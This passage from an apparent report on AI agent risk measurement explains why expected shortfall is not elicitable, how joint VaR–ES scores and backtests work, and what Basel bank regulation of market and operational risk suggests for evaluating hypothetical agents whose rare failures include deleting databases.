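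Aviation is a weaker precedent for AI than the figure of one in a billion suggests. The FAA gives probabilities only for hazards that engineers can control statistically, and it considers it infeasible to quantify flight crew errors. For design mistakes in systems too complex to test exhaustively, it lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process, with more rigour where a failure would be worse. When an AI agent deletes a database because it misunderstood its instructions, the failure is more like a design mistake or a crew error than a worn-out part.

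Numerical limits are easiest to defend for common, milder harms, where operators can count failures. For the most severe harms, a rule like aviation's ban on single points of failure is easier to verify than a numerical limit, and actual incidents should outweigh a calculation. The FAA, for example, will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion on its own if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

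## Whether a tail forecast can be scored against later events

Before an agent has been in use for long, its developer, an auditor and an outside forecaster may publish different estimates of its tail risk. To judge from later losses whose estimate was better, an evaluator needs a scoring function, which turns each forecast and the loss that followed into a penalty. The forecaster with the lowest average penalty ranks first. Some risk measures have a scoring function that ranks the correct forecast first in the long run, but expected shortfall (ES) on its own has no such function.

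### Scores for the mean and for value at risk

The simplest scoring function is squared error, (x − L)², where x is the forecast and L the loss. If the true mean is m, the expected penalty is

E[(x − L)²] = (x − m)² + Var(L).

The variance is the same for every forecaster, so the best forecast is x = m. For agent B, that is 0.20.

Value at risk (VaR) needs a different function, called the pinball loss. For a forecast v, the penalty is

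- (1 − α)(v − L) if the loss is at most v
- α(L − v) if the loss is greater than v.

At α = 0.99, forecasting one unit too high costs 0.01 and forecasting one unit too low costs 0.99. The best forecast is therefore the 99% VaR, for the same reason that VaR is the best reserve in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. These are the expected penalties for two possible forecasts:

| Forecast | Agent A | Agent B |
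|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.207 |

The better forecast is 10 for A and 0 for B, which are their 99% VaRs. The method requires a unique quantile, which B lacks at the 99.99% level. Every forecast for B between 10 and 1,100 has the same expected penalty at that level, because exactly 99.99% of B's tasks cause a loss of 10 or less.

The wrong scoring function can rank a bad forecaster above a good one. Forecasting the median minimises average absolute error, and the median is 0 for both agents. Someone who forecasts no harm from B therefore has an average absolute error of 0.20, while someone who correctly forecasts the mean has an average error of about 0.40.

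Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, used a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset's value to show that which forecaster scores best can depend on the scoring function. A statistician who knew how the simulation worked always reported the correct mean for the next day. An optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error and easily won on percentage error. The optimist won when the error was divided by the forecast. Gneiting concludes that an evaluator must either announce the scoring function in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and use a scoring function that suits it.

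### Elicitability and honest reporting

A risk measure is elicitable if some scoring function makes its true value the unique best forecast, whatever the loss distribution. Formally, a measure T is elicitable over a class of distributions if there is a function S such that, for every distribution F in the class,

E[S(x, L)] is smallest at x = T(F) and nowhere else,

where L has distribution F. Statisticians call such a function strictly consistent. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) traces the idea to work by Savage, Thomson and Osband between 1971 and 1985. It also explains how to use the definition when nobody knows F, which is to replace the expected score with the average score over many forecasts.

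Elicitability matters most when forecasters disagree and have reasons to distort their figures. If an auditor's fee falls as their score rises, they maximize their expected fee by reporting what they believe. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the auditor reached the figure. But this incentive depends on the payment, so a developer that gains more in sales from a low risk figure than it loses through a bad score still has a reason to understate the risk.

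The frequency limits in the previous section are easy to score. The probability that a loss exceeds some threshold is the mean of a variable that equals 1 when the loss exceeds it and 0 otherwise, so squared error can be used to score forecasts of that probability.

### Why expected shortfall fails on its own

The proof that ES is not elicitable uses the fact that every elicitable measure has convex level sets, which means that if two loss distributions have the same value t of the measure, a mixture of them also has the value t. Suppose a scoring function is strictly consistent for the measure. The forecast t then has the lowest expected penalty under each distribution. If a coin toss decides which distribution the loss comes from, the expected penalty of any forecast is the average of its expected penalties under the two distributions. The forecast t therefore still has the lowest expected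 penalty, so the mixture must also have the value t.

ES does not have this property, as an example at the 50% level shows:

| Loss | Certain loss of 1 | 25% chance of losing 2 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% ES | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

In the second column of probabilities, the worst half of cases is split equally between losses of 2 and 0, so its average loss is 1. In the mixture, the worst half consists of 12.5% of all cases with a loss of 2 and 37.5% with a loss of 1, so its average loss is (0.125 × 2 + 0.375 × 1)/0.5 = 1.25. A strictly consistent scoring function would have to make 1 the best forecast for the mixture, but the mixture's ES is 1.25, so no such function exists.

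Gneiting proved the general result for every level, provided the possible distributions include all those with finitely many loss values. The same argument rules out the variance, because mixing two distributions with the same variance can produce one with a larger variance.

The proviso about possible distributions allows an exception that is useful for AI agents. If losses are never negative and everyone agrees that an agent does harm on at most 1% of tasks, its 99% ES is 100 times its mean loss. Evaluators can then score a forecast e with (e − 100L)². Under this score, the best forecast for B is 20, which is its correct ES. The score doesn't work for A, because A does harm on 2% of its tasks. The best forecast for A would also be 20, but its ES is 10.

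### Expectiles

Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, asked whether any coherent measure is elicitable. Among measures that depend only on the loss distribution, the answer is that expectiles are, and nothing else is. The τ-expectile of a loss is the number e for which

τ × E[max(L − e, 0)] = (1 − τ) × E[max(e − L, 0)].

An expectile forecast e can be scored by squared error, with a weight of τ on losses above e and 1 − τ on losses below it. The expectile is the mean at τ = 0.5, while at τ = 0.99 each unit of loss above e counts 99 times as much as each unit below it. Expectiles are coherent risk measures when τ is at least 0.5.

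For agent A, the 0.99-expectile solves

0.99 × 0.02 × (10 − e) = 0.01 × 0.98 × e,

which gives about 6.7. For agent B, it solves

0.99 × 0.0001 × (1,100 − e) = 0.01 × [0.9909 × e + 0.009 × (e − 10)],

which gives about 10.9. The expectile therefore ranks B as riskier, as ES does. It also depends on the size of the disaster. If B's disaster caused a loss of 2,200, the expectile would be about 21.7.

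Ziegel's proof considers losses with only two possible values. Any coherent measure that depends only on the distribution assigns such a loss a weighted average of the two values. If the worse value has probability p, convex level sets force its weight to be

p / (p + C(1 − p)),

where C is one constant between 0 and 1 that applies to every p. Setting C = 1 gives the mean, and C = (1 − τ)/τ gives the τ-expectile. For A, with p = 0.02 and C = 1/99, the weight on the loss of 10 is 0.669, which again gives 6.7. ES uses different weights, as do all other spectral measures except the mean, so none of them is elicitable alone.

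Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, nevertheless prefer ES to expectiles. They find expectiles less intuitive, and an average over the worst 1% of tasks is easier to explain than the solution of a weighted equation. They also object that expectiles can overlook concentrations of risk when losses rise and fall together.

Agent B illustrates this objection. Its losses consist of a basic harm of 10, which occurs on every failure, and an extra harm of 1,090, which occurs only in a disaster. The extra harm never occurs without the basic one, so combining them provides no protection. The 99% ES is 9.1 for the basic harm and 10.9 for the extra harm, which add up to B's ES of 20. The 0.99-expectiles are about 4.8 and 10.7, which add up to 15.4, but B's expectile is only 10.9. An office that used expectiles would record almost 30% less risk after combining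 two harms that have the same cause.

### Scoring value at risk and expected shortfall together

A measure that is not elicitable alone may become elicitable when forecasters also report another quantity. The variance is the standard example. A forecaster who reports both the mean of L and the mean of L² can be scored on each with squared error, and the variance can be calculated from the two means.

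Ziegel left open whether the same approach would work for VaR and ES. Acerbi and Székely then proposed a joint score that relied on an assumption about the relative size of the two measures. In *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015), Fissler and Ziegel proved that VaR and ES are jointly elicitable under mild conditions.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula makes it easy to see why. Its total cost for a reserve v is

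K(v, L) = v + max(L − v, 0)/(1 − α).

The average cost is lowest when v is VaR, and this lowest average is ES. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, give a general family of joint scores. For losses with a positive ES, one convenient member is

S(v, e, L) = ln(e) + K(v, L)/e,

where v is the forecast of VaR and e the forecast of ES. For any e, the expected score is lowest when v is VaR. It then equals ln(e) + ES/e, which is lowest when e is ES. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting both numbers correctly.

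For agent B at the 99% level, the correct forecast of (0, 20) has an expected score of ln(20) + 1, or about 4.00. Someone who assumed B was like A would report (10, 10), which has an expected score of about 4.39.

Other members of the family are also valid, but they may rank two imperfect forecasts differently, so forecasters should agree on which member to use before they see the losses. The logarithmic version has the advantage that changing the unit from dollars to cents adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

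Joint scores are also useful for training. In *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), a trading agent learns to limit the CVaR of its costs at each step. Because VaR and CVaR are jointly elicitable, the researchers can estimate them by minimising a score, without running a separate set of simulations from every state the agent might reach.

### Testing one forecast and comparing two

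Gneiting's result started a dispute over whether anyone could properly backtest ES, that is, check forecasts against later losses. Gneiting thought it unclear how to assess or compare ES forecasts without a consistent score. Acerbi and Székely replied that elicitability matters for comparing forecasting methods but not for testing whether a given method is correct, and they proposed several such tests for ES.

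Acerbi and Székely were right that a single forecast can be tested. If a forecast of VaR and ES is correct, the average of K(v, L) should be close to e. For agent B, which has a forecast of (0, 20), K is 100 times the loss, so the check is whether the average loss is close to 0.20. For agent A, which has a forecast of (10, 10), K is 10 on every task. A wrong VaR can only raise the expected value of K, so it can't hide an ES forecast that is too low. Their tests use losses simulated from the forecaster's own model to decide whether the gap between the average K and e is too large to be chance.

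Passing such a test is weak evidence of a good forecast, however. In *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) simulated daily returns whose average changed from day to day. One forecaster knew each day's average, while the other used only the long-run distribution. With 250 days of data, the traditional tests often accepted the less informed forecaster's figures, which were correct given what that forecaster knew. Comparing the forecasters' scores was better at showing that a more informative forecast was available.

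The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose some deployments let an agent delete databases and others don't. An outside forecaster who doesn't know which is which could publish a single ES for every deployment, correctly calculated for the group as a whole, and pass. An auditor who knew the permissions could give a high figure for the dangerous deployments and a low one for the rest. Only comparing the two sets of forecasts would show how much more useful the auditor's are.

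Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting compare two forecasters with a Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the difference between the forecasters' average scores by its standard error. The evaluator must also choose who bears the burden of proof. A regulator could accept a developer's forecasts unless they are significantly worse than those from a standard method, or reject them unless they are significantly better. Fissler and colleagues compare the second, stricter rule to drug trials in which a new medicine has to outperform an existing one. They also suggest sorting results into green, yellow and red zones, as bank supervisors already do with traditional backtests, with yellow covering the cases where the two rules disagree. When severe losses are rare, most comparisons will fall in the yellow zone, so the choice of rule will usually decide the outcome.

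Emmer and colleagues offer two other ways to check ES. One uses what they call conditional elicitability. The evaluator first scores the VaR forecast with the pinball loss, then treats that VaR as fixed and scores the forecast of the average loss beyond it with squared error. This shows which part of a forecast went wrong, but they caution that choosing the best method for each part separately may not give the best overall forecast. Their proof also assumes that losses vary continuously, so it doesn't cover tied losses like B's.

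Their other proposal approximates ES with the average of four VaRs, which evaluators can test with existing methods. For a 99% ES, the levels are 99%, 99.25%, 99.5% and 99.75%. The approximation is poor for rare disasters. B's four VaRs are 0, 10, 10 and 10, which average 7.5, although its ES is 20. A's average is 10, so the approximation makes A look more dangerous than B. Emmer and colleagues recommend also inspecting the most extreme observations by hand. For an agent like B, only that inspection could detect the disaster.

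### Which other tail measures can be scored

Fissler, Liu and colleagues extended the joint result to other tail measures. They apply a measure such as the mean to only the worst 1 − α share of cases. The mean then gives ES, and an expectile gives a tail expectile. The resulting measure is jointly elicitable with VaR if the original measure is elicitable and has a scoring function that rises with the loss for every forecast. The tail expectile meets this condition.

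The original measure must also be elicitable. Reporting VaR and the standard deviation of the tail is therefore not enough, because the standard deviation is not elicitable. The pair of VaR and CoVaR, a measure of how bad one loss could become when another is already in its own tail, also fails. This is a problem for scoring forecasts of how failures spread from one agent to another.

Averages of ES at several levels are easier to handle. As Brehmer explains, Fissler and Ziegel showed that a weighted average of finitely many ES figures is jointly elicitable with other quantities. For other measures introduced earlier, the possibilities are as follows:

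| Measure | Coherent | Elicitable alone | How to score a forecast x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected worst loss in 100 tasks | Yes | No | Run 100 tasks and use squared error on the largest loss |
| Entropic risk | No | Yes | Use squared error between exp(γx) and exp(γL) |
| Worst case | Yes | No | No suitable score, even jointly |

The method for the expected worst loss uses 100 outcomes to calculate each score, so 100,000 tasks provide only 1,000 scores. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) studies measures that can be scored using several outcomes at once. This property, called multi-observation elicitability, is weaker than ordinary elicitability, which needs only one outcome per score.

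The worst-case measure also has no consistent score, but for a different reason from ES. Mixing two agents that have the same worst case leaves the worst case unchanged, so its level sets are convex and the objection to ES doesn't apply. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) gave another argument in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. Suppose one agent can lose at most 10 and another can lose up to 1,100. If an operator sends even a tiny share of tasks to the second agent, the overall worst case is 1,100. A consistent score would therefore have to favour a forecast of 1,100 over 10 for any share above zero, but favour 10 when the share is exactly zero. Expected scores change gradually with the share, so a score that favours 10 at zero must still favour it when the share is small enough.

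Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under fairly weak conditions, adding a finite number of other reported measures doesn't solve the problem. The same is true of the tail index, which describes how slowly the probability of a loss declines as the size of the loss increases. An operator can use a worst-case figure when deciding which permissions to withhold, but shouldn't expect to learn from later losses which of two forecasters estimated it better.

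### A scored forecast for agent B

Suppose agent B will handle 1,000 tasks a month. Before release, its developer and an auditor each publish a 99% VaR and ES per task. They also agree on the severity scale, the safeguards that will be in place, who will grade the losses, and the logarithmic joint score.

The auditor knows B's true loss distribution and reports a VaR of 0 and an ES of 20. The developer never saw a disaster in testing and assumes that B's only harms are losses of 10 on 0.9% of tasks. It therefore reports a VaR of 0 and an ES of 9. After release, the grader records the loss on every task, which leads to these scores:

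| Loss on one task | Probability | Auditor's score | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.09% | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 53.0 | 113.3 |
| 1,100 | 0.01% | 5,503.0 | 12,224.4 |
| Expected score | | 4.00 | 4.42 |

The auditor has the better expected score, but the developer will have the better average in roughly 84% of months, because about 90% of months contain no disaster. Even after a year, the developer has about a 30% chance of being ahead. A prize for the best forecast each month would therefore encourage forecasters to ignore the risk of disaster. Paying each forecaster according to their own total score avoids this problem for anyone who cares only about the expected payment.

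The expected Diebold–Mariano statistic would reach 1.645, the usual cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level, after about 69,000 tasks, or almost six years. About seven disasters would have occurred by then, and the test would have only about an even chance of favouring the auditor. These figures are optimistic, because the test assumes that the average score is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful with so few disasters. The operator would probably have replaced the model long before the comparison was finished.

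Publishing a complete loss distribution avoids the elicitability problem, since anyone can calculate ES from it. Ziegel suggests this approach, and evaluators can compare such forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score. This score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome at every possible threshold:

∫ (F(x) − 1{L ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of a loss of at most x, and 1{L ≤ x} is 1 if the actual loss was at most x and 0 otherwise.

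If the auditor and developer published full distributions, leaving out the disaster would worsen the developer's expected score by only 0.000011, from about 0.199. The same test would need about 109,000 tasks, more than the joint score requires. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that every proper scoring rule, meaning one under which no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, can give almost identical expected scores to forecasts with very different worst cases or tail indices. Giving more weight to the tail doesn't remove this weakness.

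An evaluator can get results sooner by scoring forecasters across many deployments. Seventy agents like B, each handling 1,000 tasks a month, would complete about as many tasks in one month as one agent does in six years. The gain would be much smaller if the agents shared a model and failed together. Forecasters could also predict the number of incidents of each severity. Expected counts are elicitable, and *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) applies consistent scores to forecasts of events that occur at irregular times or places. Scores for minor incidents would accumulate quickly, but someone who predicts mistaken refunds well may be no better than others at predicting deleted databases.

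All of these scores depend on the grader finding the disasters. Anthropic's first scan for unauthorised access missed one of the four incidents the company eventually reported. If the grader recorded fewer than about 37% of B's disasters and treated the rest as harmless, the developer's forecast would score better even in the long run.

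## The change from value at risk to expected shortfall in bank regulation

Bank supervisors chose between value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) before statisticians had settled how to score ES forecasts. Their choice affects how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international forum of supervisors, writes standards that national authorities turn into law. It adopted VaR for trading losses in 1996 and replaced it with ES in 2016, but as of late 2026 the EU, the UK and the US had not put the replacement into force.

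### From the 1996 rules to the 2016 standard

The 1996 rules let a bank calculate its capital requirement with its own model. Every day, the model had to estimate the 99% VaR of the bank's trading positions over ten trading days, using at least a year of market data. According to the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), the requirement was the higher of

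- the previous day's VaR
- three times the average VaR over the past 60 business days.

Many banks complained that a multiplier of 3 was too high. The Committee kept it, partly because markets produce more extreme movements than a normal distribution predicts, and partly because models cannot anticipate exceptional events. The multiplier was therefore a rough allowance for the losses that VaR leaves out. It has no effect when VaR is zero, as Agent B's 99% VaR is.

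Banks' losses in the financial crisis of 2007–2009 showed that the requirements were too low. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) gives several reasons. VaR did not account for losses with a probability below 1%, which encouraged banks to hold positions that did well in normal conditions and very badly in rare ones. Banks had also assumed that they could sell or hedge their positions within ten days, and that losses in one market would offset gains in another as they had before the crisis. Both assumptions failed when many banks tried to exit similar positions at once. Only the omission of rare losses was a fault of VaR itself, so an ES calculated from the same calm years and the same ten-day period would also have been too low.

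The Committee began by changing the data. In July 2009 it added a requirement based on "stressed VaR", which banks calculated as if a past crisis were happening again. It then turned to the measure. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with ES, and a second draft, the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), set the level at 97.5%. Both changes became an international standard in the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016). Banks must calculate ES daily for the whole bank and for every trading desk that uses a model, under the rule text in BIS's *Calculation of expected shortfall*. (BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee.)

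The new ES has to reflect a crisis, but many of the prices a bank needs have no records that go back far enough. The 2013 draft solved this with a scaling formula. A bank picks a reduced set of prices with long histories, finds the 12 months that would have been worst for its current portfolio, and calculates

ES = ES(reduced set, worst year) × ES(full set, now) / ES(reduced set, now).

If the reduced set gives an ES of 90 for the worst year and 30 for the present, and the full set gives 40 for the present, the result is 90 × 40/30 = 120. An AI company could try something similar by attacking an agent on a few tasks and scaling up the harm. This would work poorly for agent B, because a small set of ordinary tasks would usually contain no disaster, so the ratio would reflect only mistaken refunds.

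In insurance regulation, the EU's Solvency II rules use the 99.5% VaR of an insurer's annual loss, while the Swiss Solvency Test uses the 99% ES (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016, *Multinomial VaR Backtests*).

### Why the Committee chose 97.5%

The Committee expected 97.5% ES to capture roughly as much risk as 99% VaR. For a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the 99% VaR is 2.326σ. The 97.5% ES is

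φ(1.960)/0.025 × σ = 2.338σ,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and 1.960 is its 97.5% quantile. The two figures differ by only half a percent. A bank with normally distributed losses would therefore see almost no change, while a bank with a heavier tail would need more capital.

The match depends on the shape of the distribution. In the table, the Pareto distributions have P(L > x) = x^(−a) for losses of at least 1, so a smaller a means a heavier tail.

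| Loss distribution | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | ES divided by VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 1 | 2.33 | 2.34 | 1.01 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 3.75 | 3.99 | 1.07 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 10 | 12.6 | 1.26 |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 21.5 | 35.1 | 1.63 |
| Agent A | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Agent B | 0 | 8 | Undefined |

For the Pareto distributions, the ratio of 97.5% ES to 99% VaR is a/(a − 1) × 0.4^(1/a), which grows without limit as a falls towards 1. Hull and White likewise expect 97.5% ES to be noticeably higher than 99% VaR when losses are not normally distributed (*Hull and White on the pros and cons of expected shortfall*).

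Both agents do harm on fewer than 2.5% of tasks, so their 97.5% expected shortfall is 40 times their mean loss of 0.20. An evaluator who copied the Basel level would give both agents a score of 8 and miss the difference between them. The Basel Committee chose 97.5% for continuity with an older figure for trading desks, and that reason does not apply to agents that rarely fail.

### The dispute over backtesting

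In 2013 the trade magazine *Risk* reported in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* that Paul Embrechts, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, had argued that the Committee should keep VaR because nobody could properly backtest ES. Gneiting had recently shown that ES is not elicitable, and many people took this to mean that ES could not be tested.

Hull and White raise more practical problems with testing ES. Supervisors usually test a model on 250 days of results. Losses should exceed the 97.5% VaR on about six of those days, which is a small sample for checking an average. A stressed ES is harder still to test, because it is meant to predict losses in another crisis and there is no other crisis to test it on.

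The 2016 standard avoids these problems by testing VaR instead of ES. Banks calculate capital from a stressed ES, but supervisors check the model mainly by counting the days on which losses exceed a one-day VaR based on recent data. A trading desk may keep using its model unless it has more than 12 such days a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at 97.5%. A correct model would average about 2.5 days at 99% and 6 at 97.5%. Hull and White call it strange to test one measure and set capital with another. Carver, in *Back-testing expected shortfall*, reports the regulators' reply that testing VaR is sufficient, and the objection that this leaves out the tail, even though capturing the tail was the main reason for changing to ES.

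The objection is sound. In the earlier contest to forecast agent B's losses, only the auditor knew about the disaster, but the auditor and the developer both gave a 99% VaR of 0. So the number of losses above VaR would be the same for both forecasts, however many databases B deleted.

Kratz and colleagues propose a better test that remains simple, based on Emmer and colleagues' approximation of ES by four VaRs. The bank forecasts VaR at 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%, and the supervisor counts how many of the four each day's loss exceeds. Over 250 days, a correct model should produce about 244 days with no exceedance and about 1.6 days in each of the four other groups. A standard version of the test adds up

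(observed days − expected days)² / expected days

across the five groups and rejects the model if the total is too high. Because the expected counts are so small, the researchers also examine a version with a correction for this. In their simulations, tests with four or more levels were much better than a single VaR at detecting models that misjudged the tail. The Committee has also told banks to consider more advanced tests, including tests at several levels.

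The test needs two changes to work for AI agents. It assumes that losses vary continuously, so that they exceed the 97.5% VaR 2.5% of the time. B's 97.5% VaR is 0, and its losses exceed 0 on only 0.91% of tasks, so a correct forecast would look wrong unless the evaluator replaced 2.5% with the forecast's own probability of a loss above 0. The test also treats all losses above the highest VaR level alike. B's VaR at that level is 10, so the test would distinguish a deleted database from a mistaken refund, but not a loss of 11 from a loss of 1,100. An evaluator would need to record the largest losses separately.

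### Too few losses in the tail

*An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts et al., 2014), whose title uses an informal name for the proposals, broadened the criticism. It accepts that ES improves on VaR because it better reflects the size of extreme losses and adds up correctly when risks are combined. But it warns that both measures are nearly impossible to estimate accurately at high confidence levels.

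The risk consultant David Rowe called expected shortfall a false promise. His criticism is strongest when the data contain no extreme losses, because the average over the tail then comes from the analyst's assumptions, even though it looks more informative than a quantile. Hull and White cite research by Yamai and Yoshiba that compared the two measures at the same confidence level and with the same amount of data. VaR and ES were about equally accurate for normally distributed losses, but VaR was more accurate when the tail was heavy. This result casts some doubt on the Committee's 2013 claim that 97.5% ES would generally be more stable than 99% VaR. Hull and White accept that the lower confidence level should help somewhat, since it puts more observations in the tail.

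A large dataset can contain little information if its observations overlap. For some assets, the 2013 draft would have required banks to measure price changes over 120 days, starting a new 120-day window each day. In 250 such windows, one day's price jump could appear 120 times. The average would be unbiased but much less reliable than an average of 250 separate observations. Repeated runs of an AI agent on near-identical tasks can also provide much less information than the number of runs suggests.

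The Committee's best reply was to accept that some tails can't be estimated and to limit where banks may use ES. If a bank has too few real prices for an asset, it must leave that risk out of ES and set capital for it with a stress test. Under the 2019 revision, the bank generally needs at least four real prices in a 90-day period, or 100 over the past 12 months.

### Should one extreme loss change the result?

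Another objection concerns robustness, meaning that a small change in the data should not greatly change the measure. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* cites an argument by Kou, Peng and Heyde that a measure must be robust if regulators use it to enforce the law. The paper proposes the median shortfall, which is the median of the tail losses instead of their mean.

The median shortfall would not be useful for evaluating agents like B. Most of B's worst 100 tasks in 10,000 cause a loss of 10, so their median loss is 10, the same as A's. The disaster would affect the result only if it made up more than half the tail, which would require a level above 99.98%.

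Emmer and colleagues reply that extreme losses in finance and insurance are facts, not measurement errors. Insurers may even measure large claims more accurately than small ones because they examine them more closely. That is a good defence of ES for banks, which record losses in money, but a weaker one for AI evaluations in which a language model grades severity. If the judge wrongly gave one of A's 10,000 tasks a loss of 1,100, A's 99% ES would rise from 10 to

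(1,100 + 99 × 10)/100 = 20.9.

That is higher than B's true ES of 20, so a single grading error would reverse the ranking. The simplest protection is to have people check every case with a very high grade, and there should be few of these.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The 2016 standard gave national supervisors until January 2019 to finish their rules. The Basel Committee's revised *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) moved the date to January 2022, and the Committee's members later added a year because of the pandemic. The revision also made the standard less demanding. Trading risk made up 4.4% of banks' risk-weighted assets (the total used to set capital requirements) under the old rules. The Committee estimated that this share would have been 7.2% under the 2016 standard and 5.3% after the revision.

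The EU has both delayed the rules and softened them, as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) sets out. The Commission postponed the new capital requirements from January 2025 to January 2026, and then to 1 January 2027, which was the last delay the law allowed. On 4 June 2026 it adopted a further act that keeps the 2027 date but relaxes the rules until the end of 2029:

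- A desk can keep its model even if the model does not explain the desk's actual profits and losses well enough.
- Banks need fewer price observations to include a risk in ES.
- Banks may calculate the model's results weekly instead of daily.
- A bank whose requirement would rise under the new rules may apply a multiplier that offsets the increase.

With the multiplier, the change of measure need not raise any EU bank's overall trading requirement before 2030. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU had three months to object, extendable by another three, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026). Without an objection, the relief applies from 1 January 2027.

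In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed adopting Basel's standards for expected shortfall (ES). The European Commission expects the UK to apply the standardised rules, which don't depend on banks' own models, from 2027 and the ES models from 2028. The US published a new proposal on 19 March 2026 that departs from the Basel standard and has no clear starting date. Canada and Japan already apply the standard.

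The Commission justifies the delays and the relief mainly by the need to protect EU banks from competitors under looser rules, not by any doubt about ES, so the slow adoption is poor evidence against the measure. The slow adoption also means that few countries have used ES to set capital requirements, so there is little experience of how it performs in a crisis.

### Operational risk

Trading losses are an imperfect comparison for AI incidents because a trading desk makes or loses money every day. Operational losses are a closer comparison. They result from failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events, and include losses from fraud and software failures. If a bank's AI agent sent money to the wrong account, the bank would record an operational loss.

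Under the Basel II rules, published in 2004, a bank could use its own model to estimate the 99.9% VaR of its annual operational losses, a loss it should exceed in only one year in a thousand. It combined its own records, which usually covered five years, with other banks' losses and experts' scenarios. It then fitted one distribution to the number of losses in a year and another to their size, and simulated many thousands of years. Embrechts and other academics had warned in 2001 that the available databases could not support such models. The models mattered because operational risk could account for 20% to 30% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, as *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* notes.

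A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose a bank has an average of 20 losses a year above $1 million, and the probability that one of these exceeds x million is x^(−a). The largest loss in a one-in-a-thousand year is then about

(20/0.001)^(1/a) million dollars.

With a = 1.5, the estimated loss is about $740 million. Five years of records would contain about 100 losses that could be used to estimate a, giving a standard error of about 0.15. The data would be compatible with values of a within two standard errors, from 1.2, which gives a loss of $3.8 billion, to 1.8, which gives $245 million. The larger loss is about 16 times the smaller. The calculation also assumes that the same formula describes losses far larger than any the bank has recorded.

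Expert judgement may not help. The same academic response quotes a former employee of the British bank HBOS, whose outside adviser estimated that an event would happen once in 100,000 years. The bank submitted a figure of once in 10,000 years, and the event happened a year and a half later. The employee thought the estimate may have been right and the bank unlucky.

Bad luck is a poor explanation, because at a rate of once in 10,000 years the event had only a 0.015% chance of happening within 18 months. At a rate of once in 20 years, the chance would have been about 7%. If someone had initially been 99% confident in the bank's figure and had given the higher rate a 1% chance, the event would have shifted their odds to almost five to one in favour of the higher rate.

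The Basel Committee withdrew the modelling approach in its December 2017 reforms. Capital had been too low to cover some banks' losses in the crisis, and misconduct and weak controls had proved hard to model. Banks' methods also varied so much that supervisors couldn't readily compare the results. The replacement is a fixed formula:

capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (H/B)^0.8).

B is a charge of 12% to 18% on a measure of the bank's income, and H is 15 times its average annual operational loss over the past ten years. The capital requirement equals B when H equals B, and is only 24% higher when H is twice B. A bank with no recorded losses must still hold 54% of B. Smaller banks hold B regardless of their losses, and national supervisors may apply that rule to every bank, as the EU and the UK have done.

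The formula needs no estimate of a one-in-a-thousand-year loss, and a bank would find it hard to lower its capital requirement by adjusting a model. But the formula barely distinguishes safe operations from dangerous ones. Two firms with the same income and no recorded disasters would need the same capital even if one used agent A and the other used agent B. Removing B's permission to delete databases would not reduce a firm's requirement either. A similar charge on AI companies could require those with larger deployments to hold more money against harm, but it would not help a buyer choose between agents.

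### What AI evaluators can use

A trading desk produces a gain or loss in money every day, and capital can cover its losses. An AI agent may produce thousands of harmless results before one informative failure, and an evaluator often has to grade the harm. As Nagaraj and Lee argue, a financial reserve is no substitute for preventing irreversible harm. There is therefore no particular reason to apply Basel's confidence levels, multipliers and permitted numbers of exceedances to AI.

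The Committee's reason for abandoning VaR applies to AI systems, because a limit on VaR gives a developer no reason to prevent disasters that are rarer than the tail probability. Its practice of treating risks differently according to how much data there is also applies. In 10,000 tasks, agent B makes about 90 mistaken refunds, which is enough to estimate the losses from refunds, but it deletes only about one database, which is too few to estimate the losses from deletions. An operator could use ES for the refunds and a stress test for the deletion, in which it assumes that the deletion happens and works out how much the company could recover from backups.

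Basel also lets a trading desk use its own model only while the desk passes certain tests. A desk that fails has to return to the standardised rules, which normally require more capital. An operator could likewise let an agent issue larger refunds once its record supports a low estimate of the loss, and restore the original limits if later losses exceed the forecast. This is harder when the agent's underlying model is updated, because the old version's failures may reveal little about the new one, whereas a bank can collect prices for the same bond for years.

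## Estimating the tail from a limited number of test runs

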